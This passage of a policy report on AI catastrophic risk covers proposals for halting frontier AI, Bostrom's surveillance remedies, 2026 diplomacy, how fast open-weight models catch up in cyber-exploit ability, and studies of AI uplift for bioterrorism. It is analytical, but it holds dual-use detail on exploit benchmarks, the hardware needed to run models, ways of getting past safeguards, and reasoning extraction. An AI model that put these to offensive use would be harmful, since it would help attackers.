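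These limits fit superintelligence better than they fit biological weapons. AlphaFold, the protein model, took far less than 10^22 operations to train, so a similar model would need no approval. Controlling specialised biological models would require separate rules.

### Members and non-members

The United States and China would lead the agreement through an Executive Council, where each would have a veto. The council could add other members later. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped, a developer elsewhere would probably catch up within a couple of years, so Scher and colleagues want every country to join.

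The main incentive to join is access to AI chips. Members could buy chips and use them under inspection, but would normally refuse to sell chips or chipmaking equipment to non-members. Non-members could still rent monitored chips over the internet.

A country that tried to build superintelligence would usually face sanctions and visa bans first. As a last resort, members could sabotage its project, seize its chips or bomb its data centres, and other members would promise not to retaliate. A member could withdraw from the agreement with a year's notice, but it would have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and could still be attacked afterwards.

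Scher and colleagues want the halt to last until researchers can reliably control advanced AI, which may take decades. They admit that governments do not yet have the political will for it.

Barnett and colleagues describe a simpler alternative, a worldwide pause in making AI chips. Only a few dozen factories make the most advanced chips, so rival governments could easily check that production had stopped. But chips already in use would keep working, so the pause would have to begin before the world had enough of them to build a dangerous system.

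### How a halt could fail

According to Scher and colleagues, better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of AI to a third each year. At that pace, a dangerous capability that now takes 10^26 operations would need fewer than 10^24 after about four years, and after about eight years a developer could train it without any oversight. If the research ban made algorithms improve only a third as fast, this would take about 13 and 25 years instead. A halt lasting decades would therefore have to keep lowering its computing limits, and inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller groups of chips. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers, and they think it would be wrong to try.

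Stockpiled chips could end a halt much sooner. The draft treaty lets countries keep their chips so that people can go on using existing AI services. Sixteen H100s take 7.3 days to perform 10^22 operations, according to Scher and colleagues. Working together equally efficiently, 100,000 H100s could perform 10^26 operations, a hundred times the limit, in about 12 days. A country accused of cheating has five days to explain itself, so even rivals that noticed on the first day would have about a week left to act.

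If members destroyed the chips and the factories, a cheating country might need a decade or more to rebuild the industry. Scher and colleagues think this would cost too much, so they rely on inspections and the threat of force instead. That threat works best against weak countries, and the United States and China both have nuclear weapons. Either could also veto a surprise inspection of a suspected secret site on its own territory, leaving the other to rely on its own intelligence services and on whistleblowers.

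A halt would have drawbacks even if everyone obeyed it. Barnett and colleagues accept that society would wait longer for some benefits of AI, although they expect narrow systems to provide many of them. Defenders would not get better general-purpose tools for finding software flaws, while attackers would keep the models that are already public. Scher and colleagues reply that defenders may never catch up in some fields, such as biological weapons, and that attackers could strike first even in fields where defenders would eventually catch up.

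In the formula for total risk, a halt lowers N, the number of holders. If it works, N stays at zero for capabilities that nobody has created yet, so small actors cannot use them. No other proposal answers the aggregate-risk argument so directly. But a halt does little about capabilities that have already spread. Scher and colleagues concede that people will keep using published models, and their proposal would prevent only extensive retraining of them. Anyone could own 16 H100s without monitoring, which together have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to run many large open-weight models. A halt that began today would be too late to contain the hacking abilities of GLM-5.3.

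### Bostrom's two remedies

Bostrom doubts that civilisation can generally protect itself by refusing to develop technology. Ending all invention would be unrealistic and, in his view, a catastrophe in itself. He favours slowing the most dangerous lines of research and speeding up protective ones. This gains time, but it is not enough if defences remain much harder to develop than weapons. He concludes that only two measures could stabilise the world against most such technologies.

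One proposed safeguard is preventive policing, the ability to stop any individual or small group from carrying out an act that almost everyone condemns. It addresses Bostrom's Type 1 vulnerability, in which mass destruction becomes easy. Punishment cannot solve that problem, because some attackers would go ahead even if they were certain to be caught.

The other is global governance, a reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital interests conflict. It addresses Type 2a, in which a few powerful states have a reason to attack. Policing cannot solve that problem, because a government with perfect control over its citizens can still launch a first strike. Bostrom notes that states with strong control over their people have fought the bloodiest wars.

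Some dangers would require every country to monitor its citizens. If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, a single country that refused to do so would endanger everyone. Bostrom compares such a country, even one that refused because its constitution protects privacy, to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists.

Bostrom illustrates intensive policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that record in all directions. AI analyses the recordings in real time and sends anything suspicious to a human officer, who can question the wearer or dispatch a drone or a police unit. People may remove the tag only where there are enough other sensors, as in most buildings. Software blurs intimate body parts, and both AI and people watch the officers for abuse. Bostrom estimates that the system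 would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output.

Preventive policing leaves the number of holders unchanged and mainly lowers s, the chance that an attempt succeeds. In the earlier invented example, if police everywhere stopped 99% of attempts, the ten-year risk from small actors would fall from 63% to 1%. If countries with a tenth of the holders did no such policing, the risk would be about 10%, and higher if attackers moved there. This supports Bostrom's claim that policing has to be worldwide. Global governance would help make policing worldwide and would also lower a, the attempt rate, among states.

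The police would have to be extraordinarily reliable if there were many attackers. Suppose each of the 8,000 people in Bostrom's apocalyptic residual made one attempt, and every attempt the police missed succeeded. To keep the chance of a catastrophe below 1%, the police could miss no more than about one attempt in 800,000. *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. Fewer attackers would make policing easier, but would also weaken the case for watching everyone else.

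### Surveillance and lasting tyranny

Bostrom endorses these measures only conditionally. He says the argument for them is stronger the more likely the vulnerable world hypothesis is to be true, in rough proportion, and he does not judge whether they would be desirable overall. He suggests starting with narrower steps, such as tracking biological equipment and running background checks on people in certain laboratories.

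Bostrom raises several of the objections himself. Surveillance could protect a dictator from rebellion, or let an intolerant majority punish unpopular beliefs and ways of life. Innocent people would suffer even under a well-meaning government. He expects that after attackers had destroyed several cities, the public would support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. With 8,000 plotters, that would mean 800,000 innocent prisoners.

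A worldwide tyranny might also never end. People under a national dictatorship can sometimes flee abroad or get help from other countries, but under a world government there would be no other countries. Bostrom warns that a regime with a harmful ideology could stop anyone from showing that a better system was possible. Such a regime could gravely harm people everywhere, so it would itself count as a global catastrophe. If it had a 1% chance of taking over each year, the risk would accumulate to about 40% over fifty years. Whether surveillance makes the world safer depends on how this risk compares with the risk of attacks that surveillance would prevent, and nobody has a reliable estimate of either.

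Bostrom thinks that waiting for clear evidence of danger before building a worldwide policing system could be too late, because the system would take years to build, while a blogger might explain how to misuse a new discovery within days of its publication. He also doubts that danger brings agreement, since decades of nuclear fear during the Cold War produced only limited disarmament. He therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving most of its powers unused, but calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" because a later government could switch them on.

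Bostrom's main safeguards are to require several independent bodies to approve any use of the system and to show officials only the information they need. These safeguards could restrain a corrupt official, but they would fail if one government came to control all the approving bodies. Bostrom also argues that a careful system built in calm times might prevent a much worse one built in a panic.

The MIRI proposal involves much less surveillance, because it targets chips and a limited number of researchers. But Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a government could abuse these powers. They reply that the current race is more dangerous, because between one and ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence. That is a strong reply if superintelligence is likely soon and its makers can control it, but it does not justify watching the whole population.

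### What governments said in 2026

Many more governments now worry about AI, but they disagree about international limits. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI during the UN General Assembly's high-level week in September, up from three in 2017. That week, Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) reports that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission backed mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body.

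Aguirre (2026) recounts in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* that President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. The same month, Trump brought together technology executives, who signed an agreement based mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). The Future of Life Institute, which Aguirre heads, wants every country to halt work on the most dangerous capabilities, especially AI that improves itself.

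In November six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, promising ways to shut AI systems down. Neither the United States nor China signed. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the agreement sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the French group CeSIA said it lacked means of enforcement.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned in September that isolated pauses that nobody can verify would not solve the problem (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, he asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. He said they could start with safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework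 within a year*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries also needed common methods to evaluate and verify risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

Testing and oversight of this kind could help governments decide when to stop a project, but they are much weaker than MIRI's proposed ban on large training runs. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that Guterres leaves office at the end of December. His successor will therefore have to pursue the framework, despite US opposition to any international scheme.

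## How fast capabilities spread from the leading laboratories

The case for restricting AI models depends partly on how long a dangerous capability stays with the company that first develops it. If open-weight models take years to catch up, restrictions give defenders a long time to prepare, but if they take only weeks, restrictions burden honest users and protect almost nobody. AISI estimates that open-weight models take four to seven months to catch up in cyber capabilities, which is between these two cases.

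### Why followers catch up

Better algorithms get more out of each chip operation. Until 2017, most language models processed text one word at a time, so each step had to wait for the previous one and much of the hardware sat idle. The transformer, the design behind today's models, compares all the words in a passage at once, which lets thousands of processors work in parallel. Most later improvements have been smaller. For example, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 selects the relevant earlier words once every four layers of the network instead of in every layer. On the longest texts, this cuts the computing for each new word by a factor of 2.9, according to SemiAnalysis' *GLM-5.2 / GLM-5.3*.

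Companies publish many of these methods, so their competitors do not have to rediscover them. GLM-5.2 builds on a technique that DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, had described openly, and Z.ai has in turn published its own training software.

Chips also improve. The falling costs described earlier help large companies first, and Z.ai can raise large sums. It was worth $7 billion when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and about $65 billion by July, according to *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models.

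### Distillation

A follower can also distil a leader's model by collecting its answers to many questions and training a weaker model on them. The weaker model then learns from finished solutions and doesn't have to find them by trial and error. It learns more from answers that include the reasoning than from conclusions alone, so developers of closed models usually hide most of the reasoning. Nathan Lambert writes in Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* that a recent paper found simple ways to extract it. He wonders why American companies have been slow to fix the problem while asking the government for help.

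Researchers disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that the security company Graphistry suggested Z.ai had distilled GLM-5.2 from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Lambert doubts that distillation is the main factor. He argues that a developer cannot distil the simulated environments in which models practise, or the systems that run them at scale. Chinese developers may be able to buy some of the same environments that American developers use, because American data companies sell to both.

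A leader can lengthen the lag by banning suspicious accounts and hiding its model's reasoning if followers depend on that model's answers, but these measures will achieve little if followers depend mostly on their own training. Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos Preview made it hard for outsiders to distil, yet within five months Z.ai had a model almost as good at building exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws). This is some evidence for Lambert's view, although Z.ai could have learned from other closed models that were on sale.

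### New ability from an unchanged base model

Developers train a model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. This produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but little ability to carry out a long task. Post-training turns some of that knowledge into skill, largely through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a program or another model checks the result, and the training software strengthens the behavior that led to success. Hacking suits this method because a computer can quickly check whether an attack on a test program worked.

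Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 only 59 days after it released GLM-5.2. The two share a base model, and "every gain comes from post-training", as Z.ai puts it in its description of the model, *GLM-5.3*. The company used AI agents to build many of the practice environments. Another agent checked that each task was solvable and then scored the attempts, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Z.ai deliberately trained the model to find flaws, but says its cyber abilities grew faster than expected. The largest gains were in exploiting flaws, as Z.ai's own tests show:

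| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Best closed model in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: confirming flaws in source code | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench: building exploits for a browser component | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym: exploitation tasks completed in six hours, out of 869 | 39 | 130 | 293 |

Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits (日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026).

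The weights that Z.ai published in June could therefore already be trained into a much more dangerous model. A test at the time of release could have missed this. OpenAI's training barely improved gpt-oss at hacking, but Z.ai used far more extensive training and started from a stronger model. One modest attempt at such training is not enough for a developer to rule out that more training would make its base model more dangerous.

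Few attackers could repeat what Z.ai did, because it takes specialists, a lot of computing power and many practice tasks. Hugging Face lists only three further-trained versions of GLM-5.3, compared with 37 compressed copies that are easier to run. Other companies are the most likely to extract new abilities from a published model, and they may then publish the result.

### How AISI measured the lag

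In July 2026 AISI compared two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed ones. For each open model, researchers looked for a closed model that performed about equally well and counted the months between their releases.

The first part of the study used 70 narrow tasks, such as attacking a website or working out what a program does without its source code. Eighteen needed a technical background but little security experience, 25 suited someone with one to three years in the field, 19 suited someone with three to ten, and eight called for more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (words or parts of words) per attempt. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

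The second part tested the models on simulated networks, mainly with the 32-step attack described earlier. The network in that attack has about 20 machines, and the attacker starts with access to one part of it. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, finishing about level with Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been the best closed model even when it was new.

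AISI's estimate of four to seven months comes from these comparisons. In internal tests of models released between January and September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

The open models were also cheaper. AISI compared costs on the tasks that both models in a pair always solved:

| Pair | Model | Long run on a simulated network | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Opus 4.6 (closed) | about $85 | $15.17 |
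| First | GLM-5.2 (open) | $46 | $6.12 |
| Second | Opus 4.5 (closed) | about $85 | $12.50 |
| Second | DeepSeek V4-Pro (open) | $1.19 | $0.28 |

These are the developers' advertised prices, and running an open model elsewhere may cost more or less. For the price of one run with Opus 4.5, an attacker could buy 71 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. But repeated attempts help only if the model sometimes succeeds, rather than always stalling at the same step.

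AISI lists several limits. The simulated networks had no defenders, and the models were not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI used few such networks, so it treats their results as weaker evidence than those from the narrow tasks. When a model stalled, researchers could not tell whether it lacked hacking skill or the ability to follow a long plan. They also didn't tune the open models for the tests, which probably made them look slightly weaker than they were.

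The four-month figure also applies only to the level GLM-5.2 reached. Someone who needed an open model slightly better than Opus 4.6 had to wait for the next release, so the lag for that level was longer.

### From Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

The closed models in AISI's comparison came out before a large jump in ability. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from commercial release (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). Anthropic describes it as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish without human help. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also from April, became the second model to complete one of AISI's full attack simulations, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

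Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, four days after the US order that led Anthropic to switch off two of its models. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's cyber abilities similar to those of Opus 4.6, which matches AISI's result on narrow tasks. However, GLM-5.2 scored 21% on ExploitBench, far behind Mythos Preview's 57%. ExploitBench is based on 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, a model receives the flawed version and the patch that fixes it, and must build the most powerful exploit it can.

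The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model scored 32% on ExploitBench. It never achieved the most serious result, the ability to run any code on the target, while the best closed models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. In a 32-step attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, ahead of GLM-5.2 at step 11 but well behind the best American models at 28.5.

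Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the best closed models completed it in six or seven. But an attacker can try again, and if attempts are independent, a model with a one-in-ten chance of success has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. On a real network, however, early failures could alert the defenders.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. It gave selected security partners access first and planned to hold back the weights for two weeks. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, told Baptista and Chen that, as far as he knew, no Chinese developer had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. The weights were due about 28 August and were public by the end of September. If Z.ai kept to the schedule, it published them 143 days after the announcement of Mythos Preview, and 14 of those days were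 due to the safety delay.

### How close GLM-5.3 came

Fasano and colleagues report that GLM-5.3 produced 50 working exploits in 410 attempts in Anthropic's tests, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and so has an interest in this result, but other figures support it. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 54% on ExploitBench, close to the 57% that CAISI had measured for Mythos Preview. The comparison is rough because the two organisations ran the test separately, and CAISI had given GLM-5.2 a score three points lower than Z.ai did.

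CAISI published an assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September and called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. This is consistent with Anthropic's finding, because CAISI ranked it among open models, while Anthropic compared it with a closed model from April. By August, the best closed models scored more than 75% on ExploitBench in Z.ai's tests.

GLM-5.3 was further behind on long attacks. Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems, gave it 13 multi-stage attack scenarios. It completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, but still trailed the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). GLM-5.2 had shown a similar pattern, doing best on self-contained technical tasks in Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*.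 An attacker using one of these models may therefore get nearly the best available help with a single exploit, but still have to plan and manage the rest of the operation.

### Whether the lag is shrinking

The estimates cover different models and abilities:

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, 2025 | Cyber tests, several open models | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber tests, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
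| CAISI, July 2026 | Cyber tests, GLM-5.2 | about 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Overall ability, GLM-5.2 | about 6 months |
| Fasano and colleagues, September 2026 | Building exploits, GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview | just under 5 months, from the release dates |
| Barry | Cyber abilities, open-weight models | 6 to 7 months |

AISI has the best evidence that the lag has shrunk, because it used similar tests in both years. The later estimates do not show a further fall. Barry estimates a longer lag than CAISI does, but the difference may come from the choice of tests.

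The gap in ability between open and closed models can grow even if the time lag between them stays constant. If closed models improve twice as fast as before and open ones stay five months behind, the gap in ability will be twice as large. That could help defenders who have access to the best closed models, but an attacker needs only a model good enough for the target.

Estimates of the general lag, across all kinds of work, also depend on the choice of test. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91% and Mythos Preview 93%. But on a private CAISI test of translating programs from one language to another, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Mythos Preview 80%. Developers can prepare for a public test, and once most models score above 90%, it no longer separates them well. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2 was roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, but CAISI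 found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a software test the model could not have seen.

By August the gap looked small on a widely used index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 each scored 60, while Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 63, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. GLM-5.3 did less well on tests of general knowledge, so it may be closest to the leaders on the practical tasks Z.ai trained it for. Amodei estimates that the American lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, which allows for a longer lag than the index suggests.

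Comparisons of release dates also leave out models that companies have not released. Lambert thinks Z.ai probably releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months and have much better models internally. If American companies spend longer on safety tests, the measured lag shrinks even though open models have not improved. The lag counted from when a capability first existed may therefore be much longer than the measured lag, but outside defenders benefit from the extra time only if the developer warns them or gives them access.

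### Why the cyber lag does not apply to biology

AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other fields from its cyber tests. Biology differs in ways that could make the lag longer or shorter. A model can practise hacking thousands of times because a computer checks each attempt. Checking a laboratory procedure usually requires someone to carry it out with real materials, which is slow and expensive. Post-training quickly made GLM-5.3 better at building exploits, but similar training might therefore improve a model's practical biology skills much less.

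On the other hand, much biological knowledge is in published papers that every developer can train on. The close scores on GPQA Diamond suggest that open models have nearly caught up on textbook science. The gap was wider on FrontierScience, a test of expert-level scientific reasoning, where GLM-5.2 scored 75% and Mythos Preview 83%. Neither test measures whether a model can help a novice in a laboratory. Specialised biological models may have no lag, because a developer can publish a new one without ever offering a closed version.

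Access to existing knowledge also depends on which questions a model will answer. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models it tested. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so the result concerns the model's safeguards, not its ability.

### Who can run a published model

GLM-5.3 has about 753 billion weights, and a computer must keep them in fast memory to run the model at a useful speed. Storing each weight less precisely reduces the memory needed but can make the model less accurate.

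| Version | Memory for the weights | Hardware that could hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision, 16 bits per weight | 1,507 GB | Two servers with eight Nvidia H200 chips each |
| 8 bits per weight | 753 GB | One such server |
| 4 bits per weight | 377 GB | Half a server, or an unusually large workstation |

The model also needs some memory for the text it is working on. CAISI ran the 8-bit version of GLM-5.2, which is the same size, on rented data-centre chips and found that the lower precision did not significantly reduce performance. Producing each new word uses only about 40 billion of the weights, so memory is a greater obstacle than computing power.

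States, companies, universities and well-funded criminal groups can all buy a server of this kind, and people with less money can rent one. Lambert's guess about the cost of running Mythos implies about $100 per chip per day, or about $800 a day for eight chips. That is too expensive for casual use, but a small group with a definite plan could afford it for several weeks. GLM-5.3 has therefore lowered the cost barrier that keeps most amateurs out.

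The barrier may weaken further. GLM-5.3 is about a third the size of Kimi K3, and Z.ai has published a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, with 320 billion weights. Compressed copies of the main model already run on equipment an ordinary laboratory could afford, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. Hugging Face recorded about 410,000 downloads of the main model in one month. Many probably came from automated systems or repeat users, so far fewer people are likely to be running it.

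### What a few months are worth

An article in Lawfare calls the effort to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". It urges governments to improve cybersecurity for a world where anyone can run a model as capable as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. GLM-5.3 is still too large for ordinary desktops and weaker than the best closed models at building exploits, but the pace of the past year makes the prediction plausible for cyber capabilities.

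A temporary lead can still be useful. Defenders with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Finding a flaw protects people only if the software's owner fixes it and users install the fix, which can take longer than five months. Developers of open-weight models could give defenders more time by waiting longer to publish. If all the leading open-weight developers held back their weights for three months, the lag that AISI measured in July would return to roughly its 2025 level, but one developer that refused to wait could undo most of that gain.

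## How many people would attempt a catastrophe, and how much AI helps them

Once a dangerous model is public, the risk depends on how many people want to misuse it and how much it helps them. If almost nobody wants to cause mass death, or if those who do cannot turn a model's advice into a weapon, the short lag between closed and open models matters much less. Most research on these questions is about biology.

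### Groups that sought mass-casualty weapons

Aum Shinrikyo wanted to kill many people and had the money to try. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates that the cult had $0.5 billion to $2 billion and spent about $60 million on weapons of mass destruction. By comparison, South Africa's government spent an estimated $30 million on its biological weapons. The cult tried several times to make biological agents such as anthrax, but it probably failed to keep its equipment sterile, and its attempts to spray an agent also failed. It succeeded only with sarin, a chemical weapon.

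Al-Qaeda and the Islamic State directed their scientists towards chemical weapons and anthrax, which does not normally spread from person to person. A contagious disease could have killed their own supporters. Al-Qaeda's leaders were also wary of complicated plans. They were at first sceptical of the plan to use several aircraft on 11 September 2001 because of its scale and complexity.

Biological terrorism has killed very few people, and no terrorist has yet caused an epidemic. Righetti cites a count of nine deaths between 1970 and 2019. Five of the nine died after someone mailed anthrax to American journalists and members of Congress in October 2001. CTC Sentinel (2026) says this attack shaped President Bush's thinking about terrorism.

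Righetti also draws on a database of 581 attempts by terrorists to obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. They succeeded in 263 cases, or 45%, but individuals seeking biological agents succeeded in only 10 of 48, or 21%. Both rates are probably too high, because successes are easier to find than failures. Obtaining an agent is far easier than killing thousands of people with it.

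Individuals have the advantage of being harder to catch than groups. In one set of American cases, lone attackers avoided arrest for an average of 1,900 days after their first preparations, compared with 370 days for members of groups.

Each case lacked something different. Aum had the intent and the organisation but not enough biological skill. Al-Qaeda wanted to kill many people, but apparently not with a disease it could not control. Bruce Ivins, the suspect in the anthrax attacks, had rare skill but no organisation. Of intent, organisation and skill, AI can most easily supply skill. Aum's members might have learned from a good model what they were doing wrong, although they would still have had to do the laboratory work to correct it. A model could also replace some of the specialists a plot needs, which would leave fewer accomplices who might inform the police.

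The public record may understate how many people try. It shows about eight American incidents this century involving ricin, a plant toxin. Some experts told Righetti that more than ten people a year intend to use it, over 30 times the rate those incidents imply. Ricin cannot start an epidemic, but the gap shows that public data reveal little about failed or abandoned plots.

### Why terrorists usually choose guns and bombs

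Many terrorism researchers doubt that AI will change terrorists' choice of weapon. Guns and several types of bomb accounted for over 80% of terrorist attacks in the past decade, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a brief from CSIS, a Washington research institute. These weapons are cheap and reliable, while a failed experiment with a new weapon wastes scarce money and can lead the police to the whole network. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?* makes a similar argument and describes many feared uses of AI as hypothetical.

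CSIS expects AI to make low-level attackers modestly more competent rather than produce many sophisticated attacks. Its example is a November 2025 bombing in Delhi. Indian investigators allege that the main suspect consulted YouTube and ChatGPT about explosives. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) urges AI developers to take such conventional attacks as seriously as biological or chemical ones. A conventional bomb cannot cause a global catastrophe, though the advice may be sensible for public safety.

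The sceptics' evidence comes mainly from organisations, which have members, supporters and a reputation to protect. A lone attacker has fewer supporters to lose and may care less about failure. Terrorists also adopt new tools once these become cheap and familiar, as the Islamic State did with social media. Their caution is therefore likely to delay their use of AI rather than prevent it, and the delay could be short because over a billion people already use the technology.

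Broekaret and Clarke also judge the threat from AI by how the Islamic State adopted earlier technologies. But they warn counterterrorism agencies not to overlook rare, extreme events or open-source models. Analysts quoted in Semafor's *Experts warn of new terrorism threats from AI, drones* (2026) think the jihadi movement is too fractured to repeat the attacks of 2001, but they consider the threat from advanced technologies equally dangerous.

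### Help with plans and questions

Early studies found little sign that AI helped people plan biological attacks. In a 2024 study by RAND, an American research institute, 15 small teams wrote hypothetical attack plans. Some teams had a language model and the internet, and the others had only the internet. The two groups' plans did not differ significantly in quality. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a p-value of 0.64, which means that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large 64% of the time. But with so few teams, the study could have missed a moderate effect.

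Newer models gave more help. In 2025, Anthropic ran a controlled trial to measure how much its models help people acquire biological weapons. Participants did 2.53 times as well with Opus 4 as without it, and 1.70 times as well with the smaller Sonnet 4. The result contributed to Anthropic's decision to put stricter safeguards on Opus 4. But company trials like this one have usually had only eight to ten participants.

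Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which novices had five hours to plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus, using either the company's Beam model or the open-weight Kimi K3. This design is suited to estimating marginal risk, but not to measuring how much either model helps compared with having no AI. Reflection acknowledges that the trial was too small for statistical significance and did not test whether the plans would work.

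Tests of knowledge provide other evidence. The best known is SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, the troubleshooting test on which o3 outscored most experts. Each question gives several statements, and the respondent must pick out all the true ones. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except AI and colleagues. Anthropic points out, in describing its Claude models' improvement on the test, that the experts answered questions in their own specialities.

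An expert wrote each question in technical language, but a novice has to notice the problem and describe it to the model. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, therefore tested novices who worked with models. Their 57 participants attempted eight sets of biology tasks on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four task sets that allowed a comparison, they also beat experts who had no AI.

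The models often scored higher on their own than the novices did with their help, so the novices were not getting the most out of them. About 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. Among the trial's weaknesses, some participants found test questions online, but a flaw of that kind is unlikely to explain a fourfold difference. The models are now more than a year old.

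### Help in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of whether this knowledge helps people do the physical work. The 153 participants had little laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked without guidance on harmless tasks that resemble the steps in making a virus. Half could use only the internet, while the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

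The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), so there was no sign that AI helped people finish.

AI may still have helped people get further. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, although this result narrowly missed statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, more people completed the step with AI than without. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 times, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62 times.

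The trial was better at ruling out a huge effect than at detecting a moderate one. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The trial also differed from a real attack. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to buy materials or hide from the police, which made their work easier than an attacker's. But they had only four hours of training in using AI and could not study the tasks outside the sessions. The trial lasted eight weeks, and a determined attacker could keep going for much longer.

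One explanation for the result is tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people learn through practice and find hard to put into words. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos show people what to do with their hands. But *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) found that the models had also given bad advice.

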